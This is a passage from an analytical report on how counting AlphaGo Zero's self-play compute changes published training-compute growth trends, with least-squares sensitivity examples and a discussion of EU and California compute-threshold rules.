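| AlphaGo Zero | 6.5 × 10²⁰ | Learning |
| AlphaZero | 1.1 × 10²⁰ | Learning |
| KataGo | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | Learning |
| OpenAI Five | 6.7 × 10²² | Learning |
| AlphaStar | 1.1 × 10²³ | Learning, or everything at a low utilisation |
| Libratus | 5.5 × 10²⁰ | All self-play |
| Neural Architecture Search (images) | 2.2 × 10²¹ | The whole search |

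KataGo trained for 19 days on just under 30 Nvidia V100 GPUs. At the peak speed and 30% utilisation in Epoch AI's worked example for the same chip, they would have performed nearly 2 × 10²¹ operations, about 80 times the figure in the entry. Most of the GPUs were generating games, so the entry almost certainly excludes the compute used to generate them.

It is unclear whether the AlphaStar entry of 1.1 × 10²³ operations counts all the cores or only those used for learning. AlphaStar used 3,072 TPU cores for 44 days, half of them for acting and half for learning. At a third of peak speed, all the cores together would have performed about 2.0 × 10²³ operations, and the learning half about 1.0 × 10²³. The entry is close to the figure for the learning half, but it would also fit all the cores running at 18% of peak speed.

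AlphaStar's entry also seems to have changed, in the opposite direction from AlphaGo Zero's. AlphaStar is now the earliest model above 10²³ FLOP in Epoch AI's table. But when Rahman and colleagues listed the models above that threshold in 2024, they found no game-playing systems after the two from AlphaGo's family, so AlphaStar must have had a lower estimate then, or none.

Libratus has no separate learning stage, so a learning-only rule can't apply to it. Its entry of 5.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP must cover the self-play, unless Epoch AI counted only a fraction of the machine time. On the chart, Libratus and AlphaGo Zero therefore appear to have used similar amounts of computation. With self-play counted for both, AlphaGo Zero used nearly 600 times as much as Libratus.

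The choice also affects which system looks larger. In the current table, AlphaStar has about 170 times AlphaGo Zero's compute, but with every operation counted, AlphaGo Zero's 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP exceeds the 2.0 × 10²³ estimated for AlphaStar's TPUs. Most of the entries for neural-network players fit learning-only counting, but Epoch AI's documentation does not include it as a rule, and the entries for Libratus and architecture search do not follow it.

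### Self-generated experience as data

The database has a separate field for the size of a model's training dataset, and for this field Epoch AI does have a written convention for reinforcement learning. Epoch AI counts distinct timesteps, the individual moments at which an agent acts, so training on the same one repeatedly does not raise the total. AlphaGo Zero's dataset is therefore the roughly 5.8 billion positions from its own games.

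*Measuring dataset size in Machine Learning*, a working document behind the convention, explains the use of timesteps to measure data in reinforcement learning, which has no obvious dataset. The document also considers complete episodes, the sequences of actions used in training, and the amount of information each step provides. Information would be the most meaningful measure, because some experience teaches an agent far more than the rest, but researchers can seldom calculate it from a published paper. Episodes vary in length, and some environments never end. Timesteps are easy to find and exist in almost every experiment. The convention gives DQN a dataset size of 10 million, the number of video frames it trained on.

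Another reason given for timesteps is that dataset sizes were tracked partly to understand what data costs to acquire. In most reinforcement learning experiments, the agent generates its data as it interacts with the environment, so the document suggests "a fairly natural correspondence" between the cost of training compute and the cost of acquiring data. It makes an exception for methods that need people to label the agent's behaviour, since that labour can itself become expensive.

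This correspondence holds only if training compute includes generation. When AlphaGo Zero's compute entry was 3 × 10²³ FLOP, it included the computation used to generate the 5.8 billion positions. With the entry at 6.5 × 10²⁰, no field covers that computation, though the convention still counts the positions as data. Dividing the lower figure by dataset size gives about 10¹¹ FLOP per position, but generating and learning from each position took about 500 times as much.

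The working document leaves the wider question unresolved. It lists, for further thought, whether machine-labelled and machine-generated data need separate treatment when estimating the cost of data. It treats data augmentation, such as rotating or resizing existing images, as unimportant because this adds little to the cost of acquiring a dataset. By the same reasoning, self-play games deserve attention, because generating them accounted for nearly all the cost of AlphaGo Zero's training.

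### Legal and industry rules

Legislators have used training compute to decide which AI models face extra obligations, so they also need to specify which computation counts. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is as capable as the most advanced models and so belongs in the systemic-risk category. Developers with models near that threshold have a financial interest in how compute is counted.

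Recital 111 of the EU AI Act lists synthetic data generation, alongside pre-training and fine-tuning, among the activities whose computation counts. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) require providers to count all computing resources that directly contribute to parameter updates, including synthetic data generation, according to *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* from the trade news site PPC Land. PPC Land gives the maximum fine as 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million.

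AlphaGo Zero is a useful test of this wording, although it is not a general-purpose model. The network learned directly from its self-play games, so they would count, and the total would be about 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP, close to Epoch AI's old entry. It is less clear whether the test games between network versions contributed "directly", because they determined which network generated the training games but were not used to update parameters. They took only 4% as much compute as generating the self-play games, so including them would hardly change the total.

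In an annex to its guidelines, the European Commission describes a hardware-based and an architecture-based approach to measuring compute. These correspond to OpenAI's two methods, timing chips and counting operations. Under a rule that includes data generation, a provider using the architecture-based approach would have to add the forward passes that produced the data. The two approaches should then roughly agree.

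The guidelines are not legally binding. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines and assess each case individually. Lennart Heim and Jaime Sevilla, who co-wrote the 2022 trends paper, also contributed to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), an external study for the Commission's research centre that includes AlphaGo Zero as a case study.

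California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, sets its threshold for a frontier model at 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. The definition does not mention synthetic data. It most naturally covers reinforcement learning rollouts, since the method cannot run without them, but a developer could argue that only the parameter updates are training. It is harder to decide whether to count the compute a model used to write text for another model's original training run, because the definition doesn't specify whether preparing the data is part of that run.

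Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* warns that regulatory frameworks often leave out synthetic data generation and other methods that use substantial compute and improve capabilities. This criticism applies more to SB 53, which does not mention synthetic data generation, than to the EU rules. The omission mattered less when the EU drafted its Act, because pre-training then made up 90 to 99% of total training compute.

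The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies, has published its own guidance on measuring training compute in an *Issue Brief*. The Forum would prefer thresholds based more directly on what models can do, but accepts compute as a useful proxy until better measures mature. It also argues in favor of compute thresholds that regulators could apply them consistently and objectively. That requires developers to count the same activities. If two developers trained identical systems by AlphaGo Zero's method and only one counted the compute used to play the games, their reported totals would differ by a factor of almost 500.

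## How one very large system changes a fitted growth rate

Counting AlphaGo Zero's self-play games raises its point on the chart by 2.7 orders of magnitude. The point can make the fitted growth rate much faster, much slower or no different, depending on when the system appeared, which other models are in the sample and what kind of line the researcher fits.

### The effect of moving one point

A least-squares fit chooses the line with the smallest sum of squared vertical distances to the points. Its slope is:

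slope = sum of (date − mean date) × (log compute − mean log compute) ÷ S

Here S is the sum of (date − mean date)² over all models. If one model's compute rises by d OOMs and nothing else changes, the slope changes by:

change in slope = d × (that model's date − mean date) ÷ S

Raising a model's compute makes the fitted line steeper if the model is later than the mean date and flatter if it is earlier. If the model is exactly at the mean date, the whole line rises and its slope stays the same. The mean of log compute also rises in each case, but this doesn't affect the slope because the models' differences from the mean date add up to zero.

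Suppose a sample has one model a year and compute grows by exactly 0.6 OOMs a year, doubling every 6.0 months. Now suppose the 2017 model instead used 100 times as much compute as the trend predicts, or 2 OOMs more.

| Years in the fit | Mean date | S | Change in slope | New slope | Doubling time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2012–2017 | 2014.5 | 17.5 | 2 × 2.5 ÷ 17.5 = +0.29 | 0.89 | 4.1 months |
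| 2012–2022 | 2017 | 110 | 2 × 0 ÷ 110 = 0 | 0.60 | 6.0 months |
| 2016–2022 | 2019 | 28 | 2 × (−2) ÷ 28 = −0.14 | 0.46 | 7.9 months |

The fitted growth rate is 7.7x a year in the first row and 2.9x in the last, although every model except one follows a 4x trend. After five years, forecasts based on these two rates differ by a factor of about 140. OpenAI's 2018 chart resembles the first row, since it ended soon after AlphaGo Zero's release. Studies of the period since 2016 are closer to the last row.

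The 2012–2022 fit gives the right slope, but with much less certainty. The 2017 model lies 1.8 orders of magnitude above the fitted line, and all the others lie slightly below it. The other models would fit a line perfectly on their own, but including the 2017 model widens the 95% confidence interval for the doubling time to 4.9–7.8 months.

Two OOMs is a reasonable round number. Counting all compute, AlphaGo Zero used about 50 times as much (1.7 OOMs more) as the previous record holder, Google's 2016 translation system. Sevilla and colleagues found that the trend in large-scale models, beginning with AlphaGo, started two to three OOMs above the earlier trend.

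Larger samples reduce the effect. With ten models a year instead of one, the outlier would lower the 2012–2017 doubling time only to 5.7 months. Longer windows reduce it even more. With one model a year for n years, raising the last model's log compute by d changes the slope by 6d ÷ (n(n + 1)), so doubling the number of years cuts the effect to roughly a quarter. An outlier therefore most affects fits to a handful of very large models over a few years.

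### Recounting compared with deletion

Recounting a system's compute moves its point, so the same formula applies. In the example, lowering the 2017 model's compute by 2.7 OOMs, the figure for AlphaGo Zero, would move it from 2 OOMs above the trend to 0.7 OOMs below it.

| Years in the fit | All compute counted | Learning compute only | System deleted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2012–2017 | 4.1 months | 7.2 months | 6.0 months |
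| 2012–2022 | 6.0 months | 6.0 months | 6.0 months |
| 2016–2022 | 7.9 months | 5.6 months | 6.0 months |

Counting only AlphaGo Zero's learning compute reverses the distortion in the fitted growth rate instead of removing it. A researcher who recounts the system this way and one who deletes it may both say they have corrected for self-play, but their doubling times for 2012–2017 would differ by more than a month.

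After the recount, AlphaGo Zero would probably fall below a trend line fitted to the largest models but above one fitted to all notable models. In Epoch AI's current table, it has far less compute than the translation system but nearly 90 times that of the original Transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models.

### How sample rules add to the effect

The formula assumes that the rest of the sample stays the same, but under some selection rules, one large system also determines which later models are included.

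A sample of only record-setting models is the most sensitive to one very large system. In the example, the trend takes 3.3 years to reach the level of a system 2 OOMs above it, so the models from 2018, 2019 and 2020 set no records. A fit that starts in 2017 then has only three points, from 2017, 2021 and 2022, and gives a doubling time of 21 months. A fit to all six yearly models would give 11.5 months.

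The 2022 data showed a similar effect. When Sevilla and colleagues removed AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, their sample of record-setting models since 2016 grew from seven to nine, so the two systems must have kept four others from counting as records. The researchers caution against fitting trends to records because outliers are likely to dominate.

Under this rule, a small error in a compute estimate can change which systems are in the sample. If AlphaGo Zero's entry in the current table were 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP, GPT-3 would miss the record by about 3%, and the next record would be AI21 Labs' Jurassic-1-Jumbo in August 2021. With the lower estimate of 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP for AlphaGo Zero's self-play, which assumes shorter games and some savings in the search, GPT-3 would set a record in May 2020.

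*Scaling AI* (Lohn, 2023) used a looser rule, keeping models with at least 10% as much compute as the previous record holder. In the example, this rule excludes only the 2018 model, because the 2019 model's compute is within a factor of ten of the outlier's.

Epoch AI's 2024 analysis instead used the ten largest models at each point in time, partly because this is less sensitive to outliers. An extremely large system takes one of the ten places, so at any moment it can displace only a model that would have ranked tenth. Changing the number of places had little effect, and every choice from five to 20 gave growth between 5.15x and 5.44x a year. Changing the type of rule had a larger effect. With the same data, Epoch AI's older definition, which selected models far above the average for their time, would have given 3.7x a year instead of 5.3x, or a doubling time of 6.4 months instead of 5.0.

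A top-ten rule stabilises the sample, but an outlier that gets in still pulls on the line with its full height.

Recounting can also determine whether AlphaGo Zero itself qualifies:

| Sample rule | In the sample at 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP? | In the sample at 6.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More compute than any earlier model | Yes | No |
| At least 10% of the previous record | Yes | No, at 9.8% |
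| Among the ten largest at release | Yes | Yes, in fifth place |

*Earlier models have their current entries in Epoch AI's table.*

Outlier filters can treat self-play systems unevenly. Sevilla and colleagues compared each model with others published within 18 months and removed those more than two standard deviations below the average. This excluded five of 123 models, and they note that such models often came from newer areas such as poker, the card game Hanabi and hide-and-seek. They kept unusually large models because they wanted to study the systems pushing the limits of scale. Each choice is defensible, but together they can keep AlphaGo Zero in the sample while removing some of the small game-playing systems.

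Game-playing systems vary widely in training compute. Epoch AI's table lists 6.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP for the 2019 poker program Pluribus and more than a million times as much for AlphaStar, from the same year. A filter that removes only the game systems with the least compute raises the average for the rest, and it steepens the overall trend if the removed systems are recent.

Epoch AI's current figure of 5x a year avoids the AlphaGo problem because it uses only the top five language models since 2020. That excludes the 2017 Go systems, which are too early and aren't language models.

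### Fits that allow the growth rate to change

Some researchers fit two lines instead of one. A kinked fit requires the lines to meet at the break date, while a discontinuous fit allows compute to jump there. Researchers usually try many break dates and keep the best. Epoch AI scored its fits with the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards closeness to the data and penalises extra parameters. Epoch AI also excluded break dates that left fewer than ten models on either side.

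An outlier in the middle of the data can make steady growth look like a slowdown. In the 2012–2022 example, where a single line gives the correct slope, the best kinked fit puts the break at the outlier, in 2017. Its slope is 0.79 OOMs a year before the break and 0.41 after it, so the doubling time appears to lengthen from 4.6 to 8.9 months. With only 11 models, the penalty for extra parameters roughly cancels the improvement in fit, so this apparent slowdown deserves little weight.

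A discontinuous fit has a different weakness. In the example, the two best break dates, one just before the outlier and one just after, fit the data equally well. With the earlier break, the outlier begins the second line and the recent doubling time is 11.5 months, while with the later break it ends the first line and the recent doubling time is the correct 6.0 months. With real data, ordinary noise in the other models could determine which date fits better.

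A reported slowdown does not necessarily come from an outlier. After removing AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, Epoch AI still strongly preferred a fit with a break, although the preferred shape changed from a jump to a kink.

### Alternatives to deleting a system

If a researcher excludes a system by name, readers may object that the researcher chose it after seeing the result. Several statistical methods reduce the need for that choice, but each relies on its own assumptions.

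In a leave-one-out analysis, the researcher refits the line once for each model, leaving that model out, and reports how far the slope moves. This shows which systems affect the slope most without requiring the researcher to decide first which are atypical. The method works best when influential systems are isolated. It works less well for AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, which both date from 2017, because omitting one leaves the other in the fit.

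If the 2012–2017 example had two models a year, and both 2017 models were 2 OOMs above the trend, the fitted doubling time would be 4.1 months. Omitting either model would raise it only to 4.6 months, because the other would still steepen the fitted line. Omitting both would return it to 6.0 months. Related systems therefore need to be omitted together, which requires some of the judgement that the method was meant to avoid.

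Sevilla and colleagues used random resampling to compute their confidence intervals, which is a rougher version of the same check. Each resample has roughly a one-in-three chance of omitting any particular model, so an influential system tends to widen the interval.

Robust regression methods give less weight to points far from the line. The Theil–Sen estimator, for example, calculates the slope between every pair of models and takes the median. The 2012–2017 example has 15 pairs. Ten do not involve the 2017 model and have a slope of exactly 0.6, so the median is 0.6 whatever compute figure the counting rule gives that model.

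Robust regression assumes that most models follow a common trend and that points far from the trend provide little information about it. This suits a researcher who wants the growth rate of typical models. Robust regression is harder to justify for forecasting the largest training runs, because an extreme system may be the best evidence of what a developer is willing to spend. It also cannot restore models that a record-setting rule has already excluded.

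**Separate intercepts by domain.** Here the researcher gives games, language and vision their own starting levels but a shared slope:

log₁₀(compute) = a(domain) + b × date

With a separate intercept for each domain and a shared slope, AlphaGo Zero can raise the fitted level for games without raising it for language models. If it were the only game system in the sample, the games intercept would fit it exactly, and the rest of the fit would be the same as if it were deleted. When the sample includes other game systems, AlphaGo Zero still affects the shared slope through its date and training compute relative to theirs.

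The method assumes that compute grows at the same rate in every domain. Sevilla and colleagues avoided that assumption by fitting each domain separately, and found doubling times of 6.0 months for vision and 4.8 months for language. For games, the central estimate was 4.5 months, but the 95% interval for the growth rate was 0.0 to 1.1 orders of magnitude a year. The thirteen game systems were too few, or too varied, to show whether compute for games grows at the same rate as in the other domains.

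Domain is also an imperfect proxy for how a system uses compute. OpenAI Five and AlphaGo Zero both play games, but only AlphaGo Zero uses far more compute to generate data than to learn from it, because it generates data through search. A separate intercept for systems that generate their data through search would match the accounting problem more closely, but so few of these systems have published compute estimates that adding it would be almost the same as removing them from the fit.

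## Reported growth rates with and without the AlphaGo systems

Published doubling times for training compute since 2012 range from 3.4 months to more than two years. Much of that spread comes from where AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero fall in the period each researcher studied. Only two of the main studies, from 2022 and 2024, refitted their trends without the two systems. For the rest, the same test can be done roughly from the published numbers.

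### The 3.4-month doubling time

OpenAI fitted its 2018 trend to 15 systems, by Sevilla and colleagues' count, and found that training compute doubled every 3.4 months. Its headline 300,000-fold rise from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero is 18.2 doublings in just over five years, or one every 3.3 months. Those two systems alone therefore give almost the same rate as the full fit.

OpenAI did not publish a fit without AlphaGo Zero, but it published worked calculations for 11 other systems from 2012 to 2016, which are enough to fit a least-squares line. *Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018) gives AlphaGo Zero's total compute as 1,860 petaflop/s-days, or 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP.

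| Systems in the fit | Doubling time |
| --- | --- |
| The 11 systems with worked calculations | 3.7 months |
| The same 11 and AlphaGo Zero, with self-play counted | 3.3 months |
| The same 11 and AlphaGo Zero, with learning compute only | 4.0 months |

AlphaGo Zero is the latest of the 12 systems and lies 1.5 orders of magnitude above the trend line through the other 11, so including it makes the fitted trend steeper. Without it, training compute still grew almost tenfold a year, so most of the very fast growth that OpenAI reported remains. However, this sample is small, and its systems were chosen partly because they used a lot of compute for their time.

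Sevilla and colleagues repeated the test on the same period with more data. Training compute for their 31 models from AlexNet to AlphaZero doubled every 3.7 months (95% interval 2.8 to 6.2). Without the seven models they classed as large-scale, it doubled every 4.5 months (3.2 to 7.8). Those seven include more than the AlphaGo systems, so the comparison probably overstates the AlphaGo systems' effect. The two intervals also overlap heavily.

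Carey asked how long such growth could last, starting from AlphaGo Zero and assuming a doubling time of 3.5 months. AlphaGo Zero had cost perhaps $10 million, including preliminary experiments. Allowing for falling hardware prices, the cost of the largest experiment would rise tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. It would reach $200 billion, about 1% of US GDP, in five to six years. A technology company able to spend $20 billion would reach its limit in 3.5 to 4.5 years. Much cheaper specialised chips might add another three or four years, so Carey concluded that the trend could last at most 3.5 to 10 years.

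That conclusion depends much more on the growth rate than on AlphaGo Zero's cost. If the calculation starts from $3 million, Carey's estimate for the final training run alone, the $200 billion experiment comes only 7 to 9 months later. With the 5.7-month doubling time that Sevilla and colleagues later found for 2012 to 2022, the same calculation gives about 8 to 11 years instead of 5 to 6.

### The apparent stall after 2017

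Growth in the compute used by the most compute-intensive models seemed to stop soon after OpenAI published its analysis. In 2021 Alex Lyzhov added seven newer models to the dataset. Sevilla and colleagues report that Lyzhov found GPT-3, the most compute-intensive model of 2020, used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, the most compute-intensive model of 2017. They summarise the result as a doubling time of more than two years between 2018 and 2020.

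If training compute had kept doubling every 3.4 months after AlphaGo Zero, the largest training run would have reached nearly 10²⁶ FLOP by the time GPT-3 came out. GPT-3 used about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, some 300 times less. This is strong evidence against the 2018 forecast, but how much growth slowed depends almost entirely on what GPT-3 is compared with.

| GPT-3 compared with | Increase | Time between releases | Doubling time |
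| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlphaGo Zero, with self-play counted | 1.5x | 31 months | 54 months |
| AlphaGo Zero, with learning compute only | 480x | 31 months | 3.5 months |
| Google's 2016 translation system | 47x | 44 months | 7.9 months |

*The last two rows use Epoch AI's current entries.*

The first row is Lyzhov's comparison. In the second row, the stall disappears and the old trend seems to have continued, but AlphaGo Zero would no longer have been the largest model of its time, so it would make a poor starting point. The third row leaves out both AlphaGo systems, and the translation system holds the record until 2018. It shows a real slowdown from the 3.4-month doubling time, but growth is far from stopping. Comparing two models is a crude way to measure growth, since an unusual model at either end can determine the result.

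Another extension of the 2018 dataset, also from 2021, gave a doubling time of 6.2 months without outliers and about seven months with every model included. The outliers were one or two models at the low end of the scale, designed to run on very little compute, so the comparison does not measure the effect of the AlphaGo systems.

### Large-scale and record-setting models

Sevilla and colleagues found an overall doubling time of 5.6 months across 98 models from 2010 to 2022. They explained that the earlier studies disagreed because OpenAI and Lyzhov had each fitted a single trend across two groups of models. Most models followed one trend throughout the period. A separate group of large-scale models began well above that trend with AlphaGo in late 2015 and then grew more slowly, doubling every 9.9 months in a sample of 16.

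The split depends on judgement, because Sevilla and colleagues first picked out the large-scale models by eye and then chose a threshold that reproduced their choice. They set it at 0.76 standard deviations above the average for models of similar date. Lowering it to 0.54 added 12 models and lengthened the large-scale doubling time from 10.3 to 11.6 months. That change is small, but lowering the threshold does not test whether the AlphaGo systems belong in the group.

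The AlphaGo systems matter more to the trend's early history. Training compute for large-scale models doubled every 3.0 months between AlphaGo Fan and AlphaZero, and every 8.7 months from AlphaZero onward. For regular-scale models, the doubling time barely changed, from 4.5 to 4.2 months. So the slowdown occurred among the large models, and their fast early growth relies heavily on counting self-play. In Epoch AI's current entries, compute fell from 3.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP for AlphaGo Fan in 2015 to 1.1 × 10²⁰ FLOP for AlphaZero in 2017.

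One reader of the 2022 analysis thought AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero were off-trend even among large-scale models, because DeepMind had been more willing to devote compute to them than anyone had been for any other model. AlphaGo Master had used 22 times as much compute as any earlier system, and AlphaGo Zero doubled that. The reader argued that the two systems had made growth look steep in 2018, when they were near the end of the data, and made it look shallow in the 2022 analysis, where they fell in the first half of the large-scale period. One of the paper's authors was sympathetic, and replied that including them left the median slope unchanged but made the fit far noisier.

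The paper fits a line to record-setting models from 2016 to 2022, with and without the two AlphaGo systems. In the table below, R² is the share of the variation in log compute that the line accounts for.

| | With AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero | Without them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Models in the fit | 7 | 9 |
| Doubling time | 8.5 months | 7.5 months |
| Growth per year | 2.7x | 3.0x |
| 95% interval for growth per year | 2x to 40x | 2x to 4x |
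| R² | 0.66 | 0.93 |
| Growth over five years | 133x | 256x |

Removing the two AlphaGo systems changes the estimated doubling time by one month, which is small compared with the uncertainty. It has a much larger effect on the interval, which is so wide with them included that it excludes almost no plausible growth rate. Without them, the data fit a line closely, partly because the two systems are gone and partly because four other models replace them as record holders.

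The numbers in the table conflict with the paper's text, where Sevilla and colleagues describe the trend with the AlphaGo systems as having a "one-year doubling time". That would mean growth of only 32x in five years. The table is more likely to be right, because its slope of 0.4 orders of magnitude a year matches 8.5 months much better than 12. The table has a misprint of its own, though. For the fit without the two systems, the upper limit of the doubling time is 7.1 months, which is below the median of 7.6. (The intervals above come from the slopes instead.)

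Sevilla and colleagues estimate a doubling time of 4.5 months for games alone, with a 95% interval from −4.1 to 35.5 months. A negative doubling time means compute was shrinking. As growth slows toward zero, the doubling time increases without limit, and when growth turns slightly negative, it becomes a very large negative number. An interval that includes zero growth therefore makes little sense when expressed in months.

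Even that fit leaves out the small poker, Hanabi and hide-and-seek systems that the paper's low-compute filter removed. Many systems for these games date from 2019, late in the period, so restoring them would probably flatten the games trend. The paper also describes the filter inconsistently. The text lists five removed models and an 18-month window, but a chart marks seven models and a table note gives a two-year window. Sevilla and colleagues chose this threshold, too, after deciding by eye which models to exclude.

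### Frontier growth since 2018

Epoch AI's 2024 analysis contains the most detailed comparison, covering frontier models from 2010 to May 2024. A single line fitted to their training compute gives growth of 5.26x a year with the two AlphaGo systems and 5.30x without them. The difference is negligible, which is consistent with the previous section's formula because both systems fall near the middle of the 14-year period.

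However, a single line does not fit the data very well. Epoch AI found strong evidence that growth slowed around 2018. The two AlphaGo systems mainly affect its estimate of growth since then, which was 4.2x a year without them and 3.3x a year with them.

| Fit | AlphaGo systems | Recent growth per year | Doubling time | Growth over five years | BIC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single line | Included | 5.26x | 5.0 months | 4,030x | 239.3 |
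| Kinked | Included | 3.33x | 6.9 months | 410x | 201.4 |
| Discontinuous | Included | 4.35x | 5.7 months | 1,560x | 195.1 |
| Single line | Excluded | 5.30x | 5.0 months | 4,180x | 222.4 |
| Kinked | Excluded | 4.17x | 5.8 months | 1,260x | 201.5 |
| Discontinuous | Excluded | 4.82x | 5.3 months | 2,600x | 203.2 |

*For the single line, recent growth is growth over the whole period.*

A lower score on the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) is better. Scores are comparable only between models fitted to the same sample, so a lower score without the AlphaGo systems does not show that removing them was correct.

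With the two AlphaGo systems included, the discontinuous fit scores 6.3 points better than the kinked one, which corresponds to odds of about 23 to 1 in its favour. When they are excluded, the kinked fit is only slightly favoured, by 1.7 points, or odds of little more than 2 to 1. Removing the two systems therefore changes the preferred account of what happened around 2018 from a jump in the level of compute to an abrupt change in its growth rate with no jump in level.

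The reported growth rates of 4.2x without the AlphaGo systems and 3.3x with them both come from kinked fits. Epoch AI's text describes the 3.3x fit as the best one for the sample that includes the systems, but according to its own table and a footnote, the discontinuous fit is better. If the better-scoring fit is used for each sample, recent growth is 4.35x with the two systems and 4.17x without them. Including them then raises the growth rate slightly instead of lowering it substantially.

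The reason is that the two fits handle high points just before the break differently. A kinked fit has to join its two lines, so AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero pull up the point where the lines meet. The later line then starts too high and has to be flatter to reach the models of 2023 and 2024. In a discontinuous fit, the first line can end high and the second can start lower, so the two systems have almost no effect on the later slope. A forecaster who keeps them in the sample should therefore be especially wary of the 3.3x figure.

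The two systems, which DeepMind produced in 2017, also account for much of the apparent precision in dating the break to around the end of that year. The kinked fit's 90% interval for the date runs from December 2016 to January 2018 with them included, and from October 2016 to August 2019 without them.

A slowdown in growth is less certain without the AlphaGo systems, although the BIC still favours one by about 20 points. Epoch AI also tested each fit on held-out models. With the two systems included, allowing a kink in the trend reduced the mean squared error by about 15%, from 0.74 to 0.63. With them excluded, it reduced the error only from 0.53 to 0.51, and the discontinuous fit did slightly worse than a single line. The slowdown probably happened, but allowing for it improves predictions less than the BIC scores suggest.

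If the largest training run grows 3.33x a year from Gemini Ultra's 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in December 2023, it will reach 2.0 × 10²⁸ FLOP in December 2028. At 4.17x a year, it will reach 6.3 × 10²⁸ FLOP. The first forecast is about a third of the second, and growth at the slower rate would take roughly 11 more months to reach the higher figure.

The largest entry in Epoch AI's current table, which runs to September 2025, is xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025 with an estimated 5.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Extrapolating from Gemini Ultra to that date gives 3.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP at the slower rate, which includes the AlphaGo systems, and 4.8 × 10²⁶ at the faster rate, which excludes them. The faster rate fits better, but this is weak evidence because the slower rate's prediction is also within a factor of 1.5 of the estimate, and compute estimates for unpublished training runs are often less accurate than that.

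The same analysis contains a similar case with fewer models, in the separate trends Epoch AI fitted for leading companies. On a single line from 2012 to 2024, the training compute of Google DeepMind's largest models grew 4.9x a year. Allowing a kink (a change in slope) put recent growth at 3.5x a year, while allowing a jump in level put it at 5.2x. Both fits placed the break in January 2018. Epoch AI kept the single line because neither alternative predicted held-out models better. It does not state whether it removed AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero from this sample, but the date of the break and the gap between the two rates suggest that these models affected the fits.

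Epoch AI recommended 4x to 5x a year as a summary of recent growth and warned that the details depended on the break date, the outliers and whether the fit allowed a jump. The 3.3x estimate is the only one in the table that is clearly below that range.

### Training costs

The same question applies to estimates in dollars. Cottier and colleagues selected frontier models by the top-ten rule, but they kept AlphaGo Zero. In the first version of their paper, they describe it as the most expensive model of its time, at $600,000. That version's sample had 45 models, and costs grew 2.4x a year.

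The $600,000 figure is far below Huang's estimate of $35 million. Huang used Google's rental price, whereas Cottier and colleagues counted electricity and the value the chips lost during training. Their method implies a cost of roughly 20 cents an hour for a first-generation TPU, so $600,000 would pay for about three million TPU-hours. Learning alone could not have used nearly that many, so the cost estimate must include self-play.

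In the revised version, Cottier and colleagues dropped fine-tuned copies of models already in the sample, leaving 41 models. Growth stayed at 2.4x a year, with a 90% interval of 2.0x to 2.9x. They don't mention excluding AlphaGo systems, and AlphaZero is still labeled in a chart of hardware purchase costs. AlphaZero's current compute entry would not put it in the top ten at its release, so the paper probably used a higher figure that included self-play.

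Neither version includes a fit without the AlphaGo systems, but their influence on the growth rate is probably small. If the 41 models are spread evenly from October 2015 to December 2023, AlphaGo Zero comes about two years before the middle of that period. On that assumption, dropping both AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero would raise growth only from 2.4x to about 2.5x a year, even if each used ten times as much compute as the trend predicts.

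Google never sold its TPUs, so Cottier and colleagues had to estimate what they cost. Excluding the models that relied on those estimates had a larger effect, cutting the sample to 22 and raising growth to about 3.0x a year. The excluded models probably include AlphaGo Zero, but 18 others were removed too, so the change provides little evidence about the effect of self-play.

### Current estimates

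Epoch AI's current trend for all notable models since 2010 is based on 428 models. The headline growth rate is 4.4x a year, but the results table gives 4.7x, with a 90% interval of 4.3x to 5.2x and an R² of 0.60. Epoch AI does not explain the difference. The corresponding doubling times are close, at 5.6 and 5.4 months, but over five years the higher rate produces a forecast 39% larger.

That unexplained gap is far larger than any effect of the revised AlphaGo entries. The publication dates in Epoch AI's table average late 2020, about three years after AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero. In the previous section's formula, S is then about 5,400. Adding self-play back would raise each system by about 2.7 orders of magnitude:

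change in slope = 2 × 2.7 × (−3) ÷ 5,400 = −0.003 orders of magnitude a year

This would lower the fitted growth rate from 4.70x to 4.67x a year and lengthen the doubling time by less than a day. Restoring AlphaZero's self-play as well would lower the rate to about 4.65x. The counting rule for these systems makes no practical difference to the overall growth rate of notable models.

The change to the AlphaGo entries could matter more in a sample of frontier models. With their current entries, AlphaGo Zero ranks fifth at its release and AlphaGo Master tenth, so both would remain at the low end of a top-ten sample. No published fit shows the result, but the two systems would no longer pull up the start of the post-2018 line, and a kinked fit would probably give recent growth of at least the 4.2x found without them. Deleting them would have a smaller effect than it did in 2024, because they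 would no longer lie far above the other models.

Epoch AI's latest frontier estimate is that training compute for language models has grown 5x a year since 2020. This agrees with its 2024 analysis, which found growth of 5.0x a year for the ten largest language models after mid-2020. The interval around the 2024 figure, 3.1x to 7.3x, was much wider than any change the AlphaGo systems could cause in the fit to all notable models.

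## The arguments for including and for excluding them

Removing AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero barely changes some growth rates but changes others substantially. Whether to remove them depends on what a forecaster wants the trend to describe, not on the size of the effect.

### Were the AlphaGo systems typical?

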